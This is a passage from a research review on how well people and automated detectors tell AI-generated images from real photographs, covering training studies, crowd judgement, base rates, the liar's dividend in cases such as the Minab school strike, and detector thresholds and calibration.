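Training on the generator that made the portraits raised accuracy on single portraits by 8 to 14 points. General training worked about as well for StyleGAN2, barely changed accuracy for GPT-5, and lowered it for Stable Diffusion 3.5 by 6.8 points. The participants in the Stable Diffusion group who took the general course had already recognised more than 90% of the synthetic portraits, so they had little room to improve, and after the training video they mistook more real portraits for synthetic ones. The difference between the two courses can't be explained by harder pictures in the second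 set, because people who took the generator-specific course improved on the same pictures.

The gains are less certain than the differences between courses. Everyone received some training, so practice or an easier second test may explain part of the improvement. Participants in the specific course also learned about the generator used in their test. People rarely have that advantage in real life. A moderator usually doesn't know whether a picture was generated or which generator made it.

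Five months later, 342 of the participants repeated the second test without seeing the training again. Changes in the groups' average accuracy ranged from −7.3 to +6.4 points, and none of the declines was statistically significant. The people who came back may have been more interested than those who didn't, and they had seen the portraits before. They did about as well on 20 new portraits from the same generator, but the researchers treat that result as only descriptive because the new portraits were not matched in difficulty to the old ones.

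### Better judgement or more suspicion

Chen and colleagues trained people to recognise GAN portraits in a 2025 study that Kamali and colleagues summarise. Accuracy on synthetic faces rose by nearly 20 percentage points, but accuracy on real faces fell by 5. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would rise by about 7.5 points. If the same changes held elsewhere, the training would add more mistakes on real faces than it prevented on synthetic ones wherever fewer than one face in five was synthetic.

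The experiment with intelligence analysts seemed to show that training could avoid this trade-off. An expert gave them a 30-minute remote presentation with 50 synthetic images and 7 real ones, and warned them not to rely too heavily on any single cue. Each analyst judged one set of 40 pictures before the training and another set of 40 afterwards. Half the analysts saw the sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not look like an effect of training.

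Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 points from a baseline of 72%. They attribute most of this to real photographs, for which they estimate a gain of 14.2 points (uncertainty interval 0.7 to 27.7). For synthetic images, they estimate a gain of 4 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

The design is good, but these figures do not measure the training. The published regression coefficients imply the following accuracies before and after it.

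| Images | Analysts who saw set A first | Analysts who saw set B first | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 73% | 68% → 78% | +5.5 points |
| Real | 67% → 63% | 61% → 71% | +3 points |
| Synthetic | 78% → 84% | 77% → 87% | +8 points |

Each group's change reflects both the training and the switch to the other set. Averaging the two changes would cancel the difference between the sets, because one group moved from A to B and the other from B to A. The paper instead subtracts one group's change from the other's (10 − 1 = 9 for all images). Both groups had the training, so the subtraction removes its effect and leaves only twice the difference in difficulty between the sets. The reported 40-point gain on portraits comes from the same subtraction, so it isn't evidence that training helps most with portraits.

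The analysts did improve. In a separate signal detection analysis, which averages the two groups correctly, d′ rose by 0.36, with a small and statistically insignificant shift towards answering "synthetic". A gain of five or six points is therefore a better estimate than nine, and most of it came from catching more fakes. Accuracy on real photographs did not fall on average, which is still a better result than Chen and colleagues obtained. As with the five generators, there was no untrained group, so practice may explain some of the gain.

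The form of the training also seems to matter. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Bray and others in which written checklists of cues without example pictures produced no significant improvement. In another experiment, Geissler and others compared five ways of teaching people about deepfakes and found that visual examples and written explanations of the flaws worked best.

### Judging the whole face

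In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) at the Australian National University (ANU) taught people to use their overall impression of a face, to avoid relying on flaws that are disappearing. Synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, expressive and memorable. The researchers directed 45 participants to these six qualities without telling them how to use the qualities to reach a verdict. Every participant improved on new faces, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best came close to a perfect score. A control group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation.

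Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a near-doubling means participants began at around 50% or below. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* quotes Amy Dawel, who led the study, as saying untrained people often take symmetry and attractiveness as signs of a real human. That mistake would produce the hyperrealism found with some sets of faces. People who misread a useful clue can improve very quickly once they learn to read it the other way round, which may be why this training had such a large effect.

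A team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training online with new participants. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour and that participants also became faster.

Generators' tendency to produce average faces may well last longer than a specific flaw, such as badly rendered teeth. Guo and colleagues found an idealised style in both of the newest generators they studied, which suggests that something similar persists outside GANs. But Dawel's team used only StyleGAN faces and hasn't yet tested the training on others or established how long its benefits last. Someone could also counter the tendency by asking a generator for a plain, lopsided, memorable face.

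At least one of the six qualities, memorability, may be unreliable. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* reports that people found synthetic faces more attractive than real ones, consistent with the ANU training, but also recognised them better in a memory test. This conflict may arise because the faces people consider memorable differ from those they later remember, or because the two sets of faces differ.

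### Talent and professional experience

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Gray and colleagues tested whether this ability helps people detect StyleGAN3 portraits, in experiments with 283 super-recognisers and 381 other people. Without training, the super-recognisers identified 41% of the synthetic faces and had a d′ of almost zero, so they did no better than chance. Two groups of people with ordinary ability identified about 30% and had a d′ of nearly −0.5, which indicates hyperrealism, as they judged synthetic faces to be real more often than real faces.

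Other participants first took a five-minute course that pointed out flaws in synthetic faces and gave feedback on ten practice judgements. The trained super-recognisers identified 64% of the synthetic faces, with a d′ of 0.74. Trained people of ordinary ability identified 51%, with a d′ of −0.07. Training had only brought this second group from worse than guessing to about the level of guessing, and they no longer tended to answer "real". On a test of synthetic faces alone, they would have appeared to improve by 20 points.

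When Gray and colleagues showed trained super-recognisers a real and a synthetic face side by side, even they picked the synthetic one only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison with ordinary people is imperfect, since the super-recognisers were unpaid volunteers from a research database and the trained comparison group came from a website that pays participants.

Training improved both groups by similar amounts. Gray and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers therefore rely on something other than the flaws taught in the course, because they should have gained less if they had already been spotting them. James Dunn of UNSW Sydney, who worked on the Australian study of overconfidence, suspects that some people have a separate talent for recognising synthetic faces. In UNSW's announcement of that study, he says his team wants to find out what clues these people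 use and whether others can learn them.

Working as an intelligence analyst seems to give no advantage by itself. The analysts scored 72%, close to the 75% that members of the public scored on the larger collection from which the analysts' pictures came, and the public often had only a few seconds to look. Experience in digital forensics, the technical examination of files and images, may help a little. Before training, analysts with no forensic experience scored about 63%, while those with some scored about 74%, whether they had less than a year of it or more. Each of these groups contained only about ten people, so the difference may not hold in a larger sample. People who take on forensic work may also have been better at spotting fakes to begin with.

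### What a crowd adds

A group can do better than its members if they make different mistakes. If eleven people judge a picture independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If the picture is deceptive and each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than one person judging alone. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which combining people's answers improved the detection of synthetic faces and another in which it gave ordinary observers no advantage.

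Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI can read and answer one another's arguments as well as vote. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) analysed about a year of their discussions. Some members post a picture, video or recording because they want help judging whether it is real. Others already know the answer and post the item as a challenge, marked "guess". Anyone who calls an item AI-generated must give a reason. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score between 0 and 1 that summarises how strongly the comments favour the view that the item is AI-generated. In a challenge, the bot also reveals the answer if the poster has supplied it.

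Elmas had both a score and an answer for 285 challenges, and treated any score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI". The forum was right 72.3% of the time. It identified 95 of 119 synthetic items but mislabelled 55 of 166 real ones as AI, which gives a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 33% and a d′ of about 1.3. Accuracy on photographs alone was also 72%. The answers used to check the forum's verdicts depend on the honesty and knowledge of the people who posted the items.

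Visitors to the Detect Fakes website, judging alone, also had a d′ of about 1.3. They saw different pictures from the forum's, so comparing the two scores can't show whether discussion helps. Within the forum, comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time, and the forum's overall verdict was right on 72% of a closely overlapping set of posts, which suggests a modest benefit. However, later commenters can see earlier comments, so some of the agreement may come from people following the first confident comment.

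Over the year, the odds that the forum would call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. Its success in identifying synthetic items seems to have risen at a similar rate, and overall accuracy did not change measurably. This pattern is consistent with members becoming more suspicious without getting better at telling real items from synthetic ones.

Most of their reasoning concerned what they could see or hear. Elmas used language models to sort 10,745 comments that gave reasons, and 70.5% of the comments mentioned a concrete detail such as a hand, a texture or a voice. Only 3.9% traced the item to its source, for example with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. Challenges discourage tracing because members are not allowed to post the answer, so the figure probably understates their ability to do it.

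From early 2026 the bot also published short summaries of the arguments, and 20.6% of these mentioned a source. Elmas concludes that discussion filters out weak evidence and amplifies strong evidence. Some of the increase is automatic, though, because a summary covers many comments. If each of six comments independently had a 3.9% chance of citing a source, about 21% of discussions would contain at least one. Still, if one member finds the original photograph, the others no longer need to debate visual details such as the hands. A mistaken claim about the source could spread through the discussion in the same way.

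A larger group is also more likely to include someone who knows the subject, such as a nurse looking at a hospital monitor. Commenters who claimed this kind of expertise concluded that the item was AI in 35% of their comments, compared with 53% across all comments. Elmas interprets this as experts defending real items that others had wrongly called AI, but did not measure how often the experts were right.

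Crowds are slow, and sometimes too few people respond. The forum takes 12 hours to reach a verdict, and only 309 of 898 challenges attracted enough comments in that time to receive a score. By comparison, Network Rail inspected Carlisle Bridge and reopened the line within about an hour and a half.

### Where training is worth its cost

Training makes most sense for people who judge many pictures of a known kind, such as staff who check the portraits on new accounts. The courses took between a few minutes and an hour. If the analysts' gain of 5.5 percentage points carried over to daily work with a similar mixture of images, they would make about 55 fewer mistakes per thousand pictures. They could still use this skill when no detector was available, or when a screenshot had removed a picture's label.

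Trained people can also explain their judgements better. After the course, 42% of the analysts' written reasons named a specific cue, up from 33%. A colleague can check a specific cue, such as a floating chair seat, more easily than a vague impression that something looks off.

Looking for flaws takes time. In the single-face test by Gray and colleagues, trained super-recognisers typically took 4.3 seconds per face, against 2.2 for untrained ones, and training also slowed people of ordinary ability. The analysts averaged 27 seconds per picture, or about a thousand pictures in an eight-hour day without breaks. That may suit a newsroom or an intelligence agency, but few people will spend half a minute on every photograph in a news feed. Training in overall impressions may be more practical for them, since it made the Canadian participants faster.

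Courses on spotting specific flaws also need constant revision. For each new generator, somebody has to collect images, catalogue their flaws, make new examples and check that the lessons work. Guo and colleagues chose their generators in mid-2025, so their course doesn't cover flaws from generators released after that year.

The greatest uncertainty is whether training helps with generators that the course did not cover, which none of these experiments tested. Guo's participants always judged images from a generator in their video, and Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3 for both lessons and tests. The analysts' slides and test pictures came from the same three families of generator, and Dawel's team used only StyleGAN. Even covering a generator does not guarantee better judgement. The general video covered Stable Diffusion 3.5, but accuracy on that generator fell, and people who had watched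 the video rejected more real photographs.

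## What human error means at scale, and the cost of doubting real photographs

The chance that a person is right when they call an image synthetic depends on the base rate (the share of synthetic images among all the images being judged), as well as on the person's hit rate and false-alarm rate. When synthetic images are rare, most of the images people call synthetic are real photographs, even if the people judging them have some skill.

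### How often a verdict of "synthetic" is right

Suppose a judge looks at N images and the base rate is p. There are pN synthetic images, and the judge flags HpN of them, where H is the hit rate. There are (1 − p)N real images, and the judge wrongly flags F(1 − p)N of those, where F is the false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged image is synthetic is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. N appears in every term and cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule:

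P(synthetic, given a flag) = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

The table applies the rule to a million images and an imaginary judge with a hit rate of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 32%.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Real images | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Correct flags | 5,300 | 265,000 |
| Real images wrongly flagged | 316,800 | 160,000 |
| Synthetic images missed | 4,700 | 235,000 |
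| Share of flags that are right | 1.6% | 62.4% |

The judge is equally skilled in both columns. At the lower base rate there are 99 real images for every synthetic one, so mistakes on real images far outnumber correct flags. This judge would be right about 68% of the images in the first column, while someone who called every image real would be right about 99% of them but catch no fakes.

A flag from this judge is weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.53 / 0.32, or about 1.7, so it raises the odds that an image is synthetic from 1:99 to about 1.7:99. At the same 1% base rate and hit rate, the judge would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 32% to about 0.5% for half of the flags to be right.

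The two rates are illustrative. The first is close to the 53.2% for images in *As good as chance*, the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, but that figure is overall accuracy, which also counts answers about real images. It therefore can't be used as a hit rate, and it doesn't confirm the 32% either. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the imaginary judge would be right 60.5% of the time, which is better than the pooled result.

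Measured error rates lead to much the same conclusion. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 volunteers on the kinds of photographs people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and cracked screens. Half of the images each person saw were real, and the rest came from six recent generators. The volunteers recognised 65.4% of the synthetic images and wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real ones. If 1% of images were synthetic, only 1.8% of their flags would be correct. Even for the unusually accurate phone users in Kim and Kim's portrait study, the figure would be only about 5%.

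The base rate of fakes differs from one stream of images to another, so no single figure can be used in the formula for all of them. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports an estimate by Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. The estimate covers popular content of all kinds, so it can't be applied directly to the photographs in a family's group chat, where the share of fakes is presumably far lower. The same person's verdict of "fake" therefore deserves more weight when the picture comes from an anonymous account during a war than when a cousin sends it from a holiday.

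### What changes outside the laboratory

The example assumes that a judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same however many images there are, which is unlikely in real working conditions. At the pace of the intelligence analysts in the training experiment, one person would need about 940 eight-hour days to view a million images once, and another 300 to recheck those flagged in the first column.

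The checking workload also rises suddenly when accuracy matters most. Five days into the Iran war of 2026, the BBC Verify journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh said that more AI-generated images and videos might already have gone viral than in any earlier conflict. *AI on the frontlines*, by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), quotes him in its survey of the war's first fakes.

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, tested several of these pressures directly, using silent 12-second video clips of faces. In the baseline version half of the clips were deepfakes, participants could take their time, and they learned after every answer whether it was right. They caught 73% of the deepfakes and wrongly flagged 28% of the real clips. Other versions each changed one thing:

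- Only a fifth of the clips were deepfakes.
- Each clip disappeared after two seconds.
- Participants had to count the odd digits in a string of numbers that appeared over the video.
- Heavy compression blurred the clips.

Each of these changes lowered detection. The experiment tested them one at a time, but someone scrolling on a train may face all four together. Even its "rare" deepfakes were twenty times as common as the synthetic images in the first column of the table.

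The result for rare deepfakes fits what psychologists have found in other visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, probably because they require stronger evidence before reporting one.

Suppose the imaginary judge becomes cautious in this way and flags only 10% of real images. With the same sensitivity (a d′ of 0.54), the hit rate would fall to 23%. At a base rate of 1%, the judge would wrongly flag 99,000 real photographs instead of 316,800, but would miss 7,700 of the 10,000 fakes instead of 4,700. The share of correct flags would rise only to 2.3%.

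Still images also lose detail as people pass them on. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested people on original images, copies sent over the internet, and copies that someone had re-digitised, for instance by photographing a screen. Accuracy and confidence fell for both kinds of copy. Participants were at least somewhat certain of 52% of their answers about originals, 38% about transmitted copies and 23% about re-digitised ones. Confidence should fall when accuracy does, but people scrolling through a news feed have no reason to stop and consider how certain they are.

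Slower answers aren't always more accurate. In the evidence study by Tan and colleagues, the fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72% of the time. The slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time. Difficult images probably took people longer, so this doesn't show that looking carefully makes people less accurate. But people still often misjudged those images after about two minutes.

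These volunteers at least knew that some of the images were fake, but people online get no such warning and, as Pavão points out, usually judge a picture in a fraction of a second.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing deepfakes exist, someone caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. In 2018 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. They argued that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so awareness campaigns could add to it.

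By Bayes' rule, the same picture looks more likely to be fake to an audience that believes in a higher base rate of fakes. A liar can therefore cast doubt on a real photograph by raising the audience's estimate of that rate, without pointing to any flaw in the picture.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as fake. They ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real misconduct by politicians, and some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. When participants had read about the scandal in text, the false denial raised support for the politician, including among people of the other party, and worked better than an apology or silence. The denial had little effect when they had seen the misconduct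 on video.

The finding that denials failed against video was reassuring, but it may be out of date. Few people had then seen synthetic video good enough to make a denial believable, and the experiments don't show whether one would still fail now. They also concerned politicians defending themselves. The effect could be larger or smaller when a crowd of strangers casts doubt on a war photograph.

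### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated.

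Shashank Shekhar Jha, an Indian lawyer and political influencer, dismissed pictures of the burial site on different grounds, telling people who shared them that the pictures showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. One of his replies drew more than 600,000 views. The photograph was genuine. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News traced it to Araghchi's post, found that Reuters had also published it, and matched the burial site to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps.

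AI tools added to the errors. Some people claimed that a genuine photograph of the destruction at the school came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. According to EBU, when users asked the chatbot Grok to check the image, it replied for hours that the image was old, and users relied on that answer. This was a different photograph from the one of the graves and a different kind of error, since a real picture assigned to the wrong event can mislead people even if nobody mentions AI.

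The people who doubted the graves had some grounds for suspicion. Full Fact found that an image of mourners leaning over body bags, which a British MP and many others had shared as the children's funeral, was fake. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that Google's SynthID detector identified as made with Google's AI. The base rate of fakes among images of this attack was evidently well above zero, and an official Iranian account was no guarantee that an image was real. That was a good reason to check the photograph of the graves, but not to announce that it was fake, and comparing it with a map was enough to show where it was taken.

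In July, President Trump also suggested that photographs of American munitions at the school "are AI" (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*). An initial internal US military investigation had found that American forces were probably responsible (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*), although by late June the Pentagon had not acknowledged any preliminary findings. The research group Forensic Architecture analysed footage from a second wave of strikes. Its assistant director of research, Samaneh Moafi, told Democracy Now! that the footage shows a Tomahawk missile, and that only the United States had Tomahawks in this war (Democracy Now!, 2026, *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"*).

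Evidence of this sort comes from several sources and doesn't depend on any one photograph, so a general suggestion that pictures may be AI-generated is a weak rebuttal. It may still persuade people who have seen only one photograph. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation does its damage before verification disproves it. This seems plausible, since most people will never see the correction. But their evidence consists of individual cases, which can't show how many people changed their minds or for how long.

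### Who pays for general suspicion

*The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) describes the case of Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky decided that he was an AI creation. Their evidence was his blanket, which had the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" woven into it. People continued to call him fake even though he kept posting proof that he was real.

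Courses on spotting synthetic images teach people to look for garbled lettering. But mass-produced textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration, as Alimardani and Rigot explain, so garbled words on a blanket are much weaker evidence of a synthetic image than garbled words on a London street sign. Ismail's accusers applied a valid cue where it means little. They faced no consequences for the mistake, while Ismail had to spend hours arguing that he was real to people whose donations he needed.

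Suspicion also harms people in ordinary disputes. Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues rejected 51.3% of genuine photographs of receipts and lists, compared with 31.2% of genuine photographs of damaged electronics. They also missed fewer synthetic receipts (29.1%) than synthetic pictures of electronics (43.1%). These rates give a d′, the signal detection measure of how well people tell real from synthetic, of about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics. Participants therefore caught more synthetic receipts because they were more suspicious of receipts, not because they were better at judging them. If an online shop's staff judged receipts in this way, half of the honest customers who sent one would have trouble getting their money back.

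Someone who wants people to doubt a real photograph can also alter it to look AI-generated. In April 2024, according to Alimardani and Rigot, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Others then circulated the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating. A viewer could correctly recognise the third leg as a sign of AI and still be wrong to conclude that the injured man didn't exist.

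Distrust can put people in physical danger. During the attacks on Iran in June 2025, many Iranians assumed that their government was exaggerating the death toll and doubted Israel's warnings to evacuate. Fake emergency alerts made with AI were circulating alongside the official ones. AI was far from the only cause of the distrust, since neither government had earned much trust, but people still had to decide whether to leave their homes. The consequences of a mistake resemble those at Carlisle Bridge. Ignoring a genuine warning can be fatal, whereas obeying a fake one means a frightening and needless journey.

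General doubt may not protect people from the images that affect them most. *Deepfake smiles matter less* recorded responses to faces that participants presumed to be deepfakes. Smiles on those faces had less emotional effect at first, while angry faces had about as much effect as real angry faces. The study used only faces, so its results may not apply to pictures of war or disaster. If the pattern is general, though, people who doubt every image would respond less to a friendly face or an appeal for help but still react to threatening images.

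### Whether "trust nothing" can work as a rule

Taken literally, "trust nothing" means treating every image as fake. A judge who did this would have a hit rate of 100%, a false-alarm rate of 100% and a d′ of zero. In the stream with a base rate of 1%, the judge would reject all 10,000 synthetic images and all 990,000 real ones. The verdicts would carry no information because they would be the same for every image. This would also help people with something to hide, because the judge would reject photographic evidence against them even if they never claimed it was fake.

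At Carlisle Bridge, the rule would have kept trains running over a bridge that nobody had yet inspected.

A milder version of the rule is to believe no image until someone has verified it. This is reasonable for a newsroom about to print a photograph or a court about to convict someone. Nobody can apply it to everything they see, because verification takes time and most viewers have no means of doing it. People would have to choose which images to check, and they could easily choose the ones they prefer not to believe.

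Checking that an image is real also has limited value, because a real image can still mislead. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering in line for food at a site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid group with US and Israeli backing. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot accept that the footage was real but regard it as propaganda, because it suggested that Palestinians welcomed an operation at which people were being killed. The viewers had reason to distrust the message, but they were wrong to treat that as evidence about how the video was made.

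People can get better at spotting fakes without losing trust in real images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler and others, 2025) tested five teaching methods on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved their ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, while their trust in real images held steady. A campaign that only tells people to be suspicious would be unlikely to achieve both results.

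The most workable habit for someone who can't check a picture is to keep "I don't know" separate from "it's fake". Tan and colleagues let participants answer "unsure", which they did in 146 of 2,720 judgements. In 94 of those cases the image was real, and a forced choice would have led participants to reject some of them as fake. A viewer loses almost nothing by not sharing a doubtful picture, but publicly calling it fake is a factual claim that needs evidence, just as calling it real does.

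## How automated detectors work and where they fail

Looking through a million images would take one person years. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that two detectors took about 0.03 and 0.06 seconds per image on an Apple computer, so either could check a million in less than a day. A platform that receives that many images has little choice but to check them with software first. How reliable the results are depends on how developers trained the software and on what has happened to each image since it was made.

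### From an image to a verdict

Developers collect real photographs and synthetic images, label them, and train a neural network to give the synthetic ones higher scores. Nobody tells the network which features to use, so it can learn the wrong ones. If most of the real images are compressed and most of the synthetic ones are not, the network can do well by recognising compression, but it will then misclassify compressed synthetic images. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, note that researchers found such shortcuts in GenImage, a popular test collection.

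In *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) describe one way to reduce the problem. For a detection competition, they used software to describe each real photograph, then gave the descriptions to image generators so that the real and synthetic images showed similar things. They also matched the real and synthetic images in size and compression level.

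Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells a detector, and their account of it shows what happens to a new image. The software first resizes or crops the image to 384 by 384 pixels. Four neural networks then process it, three of them after shrinking it further, and each produces one number for "real" and another for "fake". The software takes a weighted average of each, giving two numbers, r and f, and converts them into a score:

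score = e^f / (e^f + e^r)

The score is 0.5 when the two numbers are equal and about 0.9 when f exceeds the other number by 2.2. If the score exceeds a threshold, which BitMind sets at 0.5, the detector returns the verdict "synthetic".

### What detectors measure

Many early detectors searched images for regular patterns. A GAN builds a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers several times, and each enlargement can leave a faint repeating texture, sometimes like a checkerboard. People rarely notice this texture, but frequency analysis, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns, can reveal it as a set of peaks.

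Other detectors analyse fine texture directly, either by comparing neighbouring pixels or by removing the picture's main content and examining the noise that remains. Some detectors designed for diffusion-generated images add noise to an image and have a diffusion model rebuild it. The model tends to reproduce synthetic images more closely than photographs, so a small difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is synthetic.

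The strongest recent systems start from large image models such as CLIP and DINOv3, which were first trained to represent images in general. Developers add a small classifier and usually train the whole system further on real and synthetic images. The system that won the competition averaged the results of six DINOv3 networks trained on millions of images. The runner-up used two larger networks with 14 billion parameters in total. It processes about two images a second on a data-centre processor, so a million images would take about five days.

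Chatbots that accept pictures can also act as detectors. They give a verdict with reasons, and can use information about the event in the picture as well as its pixels.

### Where to set the threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more fakes. BitMind's detector was tested on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of suspected deepfakes that people had come across online. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the published accuracy figures imply that it caught about 83% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged about 9% of the real ones. Miyachi and Uys report that it caught 58% when the threshold was high enough to cut false alarms to 1%. For 1,000 images, half of them synthetic, these rates would give the following results.

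| | Threshold of 0.5 | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images caught | about 415 | 290 |
| Synthetic images missed | about 85 | 210 |
| Real images wrongly flagged | about 45 | 5 |

The stricter setting flags 40 fewer genuine photographs but misses another 125 fakes. That might suit a platform that removes flagged pictures automatically. A newsroom that sends every flagged picture to a fact-checker could accept more false alarms.

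Researchers use a measure called AUC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen synthetic image higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. BitMind's detector reached 0.915 on this collection.

A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at its standard threshold. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a second study by many of the competition's organisers, tested a detector called DMID on images from one generator. Its AUC was about 0.92, but at the standard threshold of 0.5 it caught only 35% of the synthetic images. Most of the synthetic images scored higher than most real photographs but still fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more, but choosing a good one requires labelled examples of the right kind and some statistical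 skill.

### What a score of 90% means

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the real proportions, for example if nine in ten images scored 0.9 are synthetic. BitMind's formula does not ensure this, so researchers have to check it by comparing scores for images already known to be real or synthetic with the true labels.

Miyachi and Uys measured the average gap between the detector's scores and the actual share of fakes. The gap was about 0.03 on several standard collections and 0.07 on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024. On a large set of face swaps that included compressed, shrunken and digitally enhanced copies, it was 0.48, which makes the scores useless as probabilities. The detector was badly overconfident about the face swaps but underconfident on Deepfake-Eval-2024, where about 87% of the images in groups it scored around 0.65 were fake.

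Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on the base rate of synthetic images. If a detector is calibrated on a test set in which half the images are synthetic, an image it scores at 90% has only about an 8% chance of being synthetic in a stream where 1% of images are.

### Performance on images found online

Detectors can perform very well in laboratory tests. In the 2026 competition, the winning system had an AUC of 0.997 on unaltered images and 0.972 on images that the organisers had blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded, even though the test included images from generators missing from the official training set.

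*Deepfake-Eval-2024* provided early evidence that such results might not carry over to the internet. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,975 images that social media users, journalists and others had flagged as possible fakes during 2024, and kept only pictures with realistic faces. They tested three leading open-source image detectors, which had F1 scores of 0.41, 0.74 and 0.77.

F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of flagged images that really are synthetic:

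F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, but it does not count the real images that a detector correctly accepts. The best of the three scores is therefore misleading. The detector with an F1 of 0.77 caught 99.9% of the fakes with a precision of 63%, because it flagged almost everything and about 63% of the images were fake. A program that flagged every image without analysing it would also have scored 0.77. The detector with an F1 of 0.41 flagged too few images and caught only 29% of the fakes. The two detectors' AUCs were 0.56 and 0.53, close to guessing, compared with 0.94 and 0.98 on the collections that their developers had used.

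Commercial tools did much better. The best one, which the researchers had agreed not to name, caught 71% of the fakes in late 2024, with an AUC of 0.90 and a precision of 99%, which means it wrongly flagged only about 1% of the real images. BitMind's April 2026 version had a slightly higher AUC on the same collection but caught only 58% of the fakes at that false-alarm rate, so it did worse than the older product on the measure that matters most to a platform wary of false alarms. Miyachi and Uys also acknowledge an independent audit which found that public detection tools, including BitMind's, missed many fakes.

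Chandra and colleagues estimate that human forensic analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, because the label from a second check differed from the first for only 9% of a sample of images. But two matching labels could both be wrong. The analysts also had an advantage over the software because they searched for original sources and read fact-checkers' reports.

The gap persisted in later tests. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 mostly low-resolution political images that had circulated on social media. The best detector from a university or government had an AUC of 0.75. Paid tools generally did better than free ones but still had difficulty with these images.

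*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test. It used 600 synthetic or AI-edited images, collected by following news events and fact-checks and mostly taken from misleading posts, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten conventional detectors averaged 58% balanced accuracy, the mean of their accuracy on synthetic images and on real ones. The best reached 66.6%. One detector that had averaged 95% on eight other collections fell to 60.6%. The test did not include the winning system from the competition, so it is unknown how far that system's results would have dropped.

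General-purpose chatbots did better, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest at 79.2%. Another chatbot, Kimi K3, correctly identified a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames as fake, partly on the basis that the sign had survived the fire. But GPT-5.6 Sol classified the same picture as real because the light and terrain looked right.

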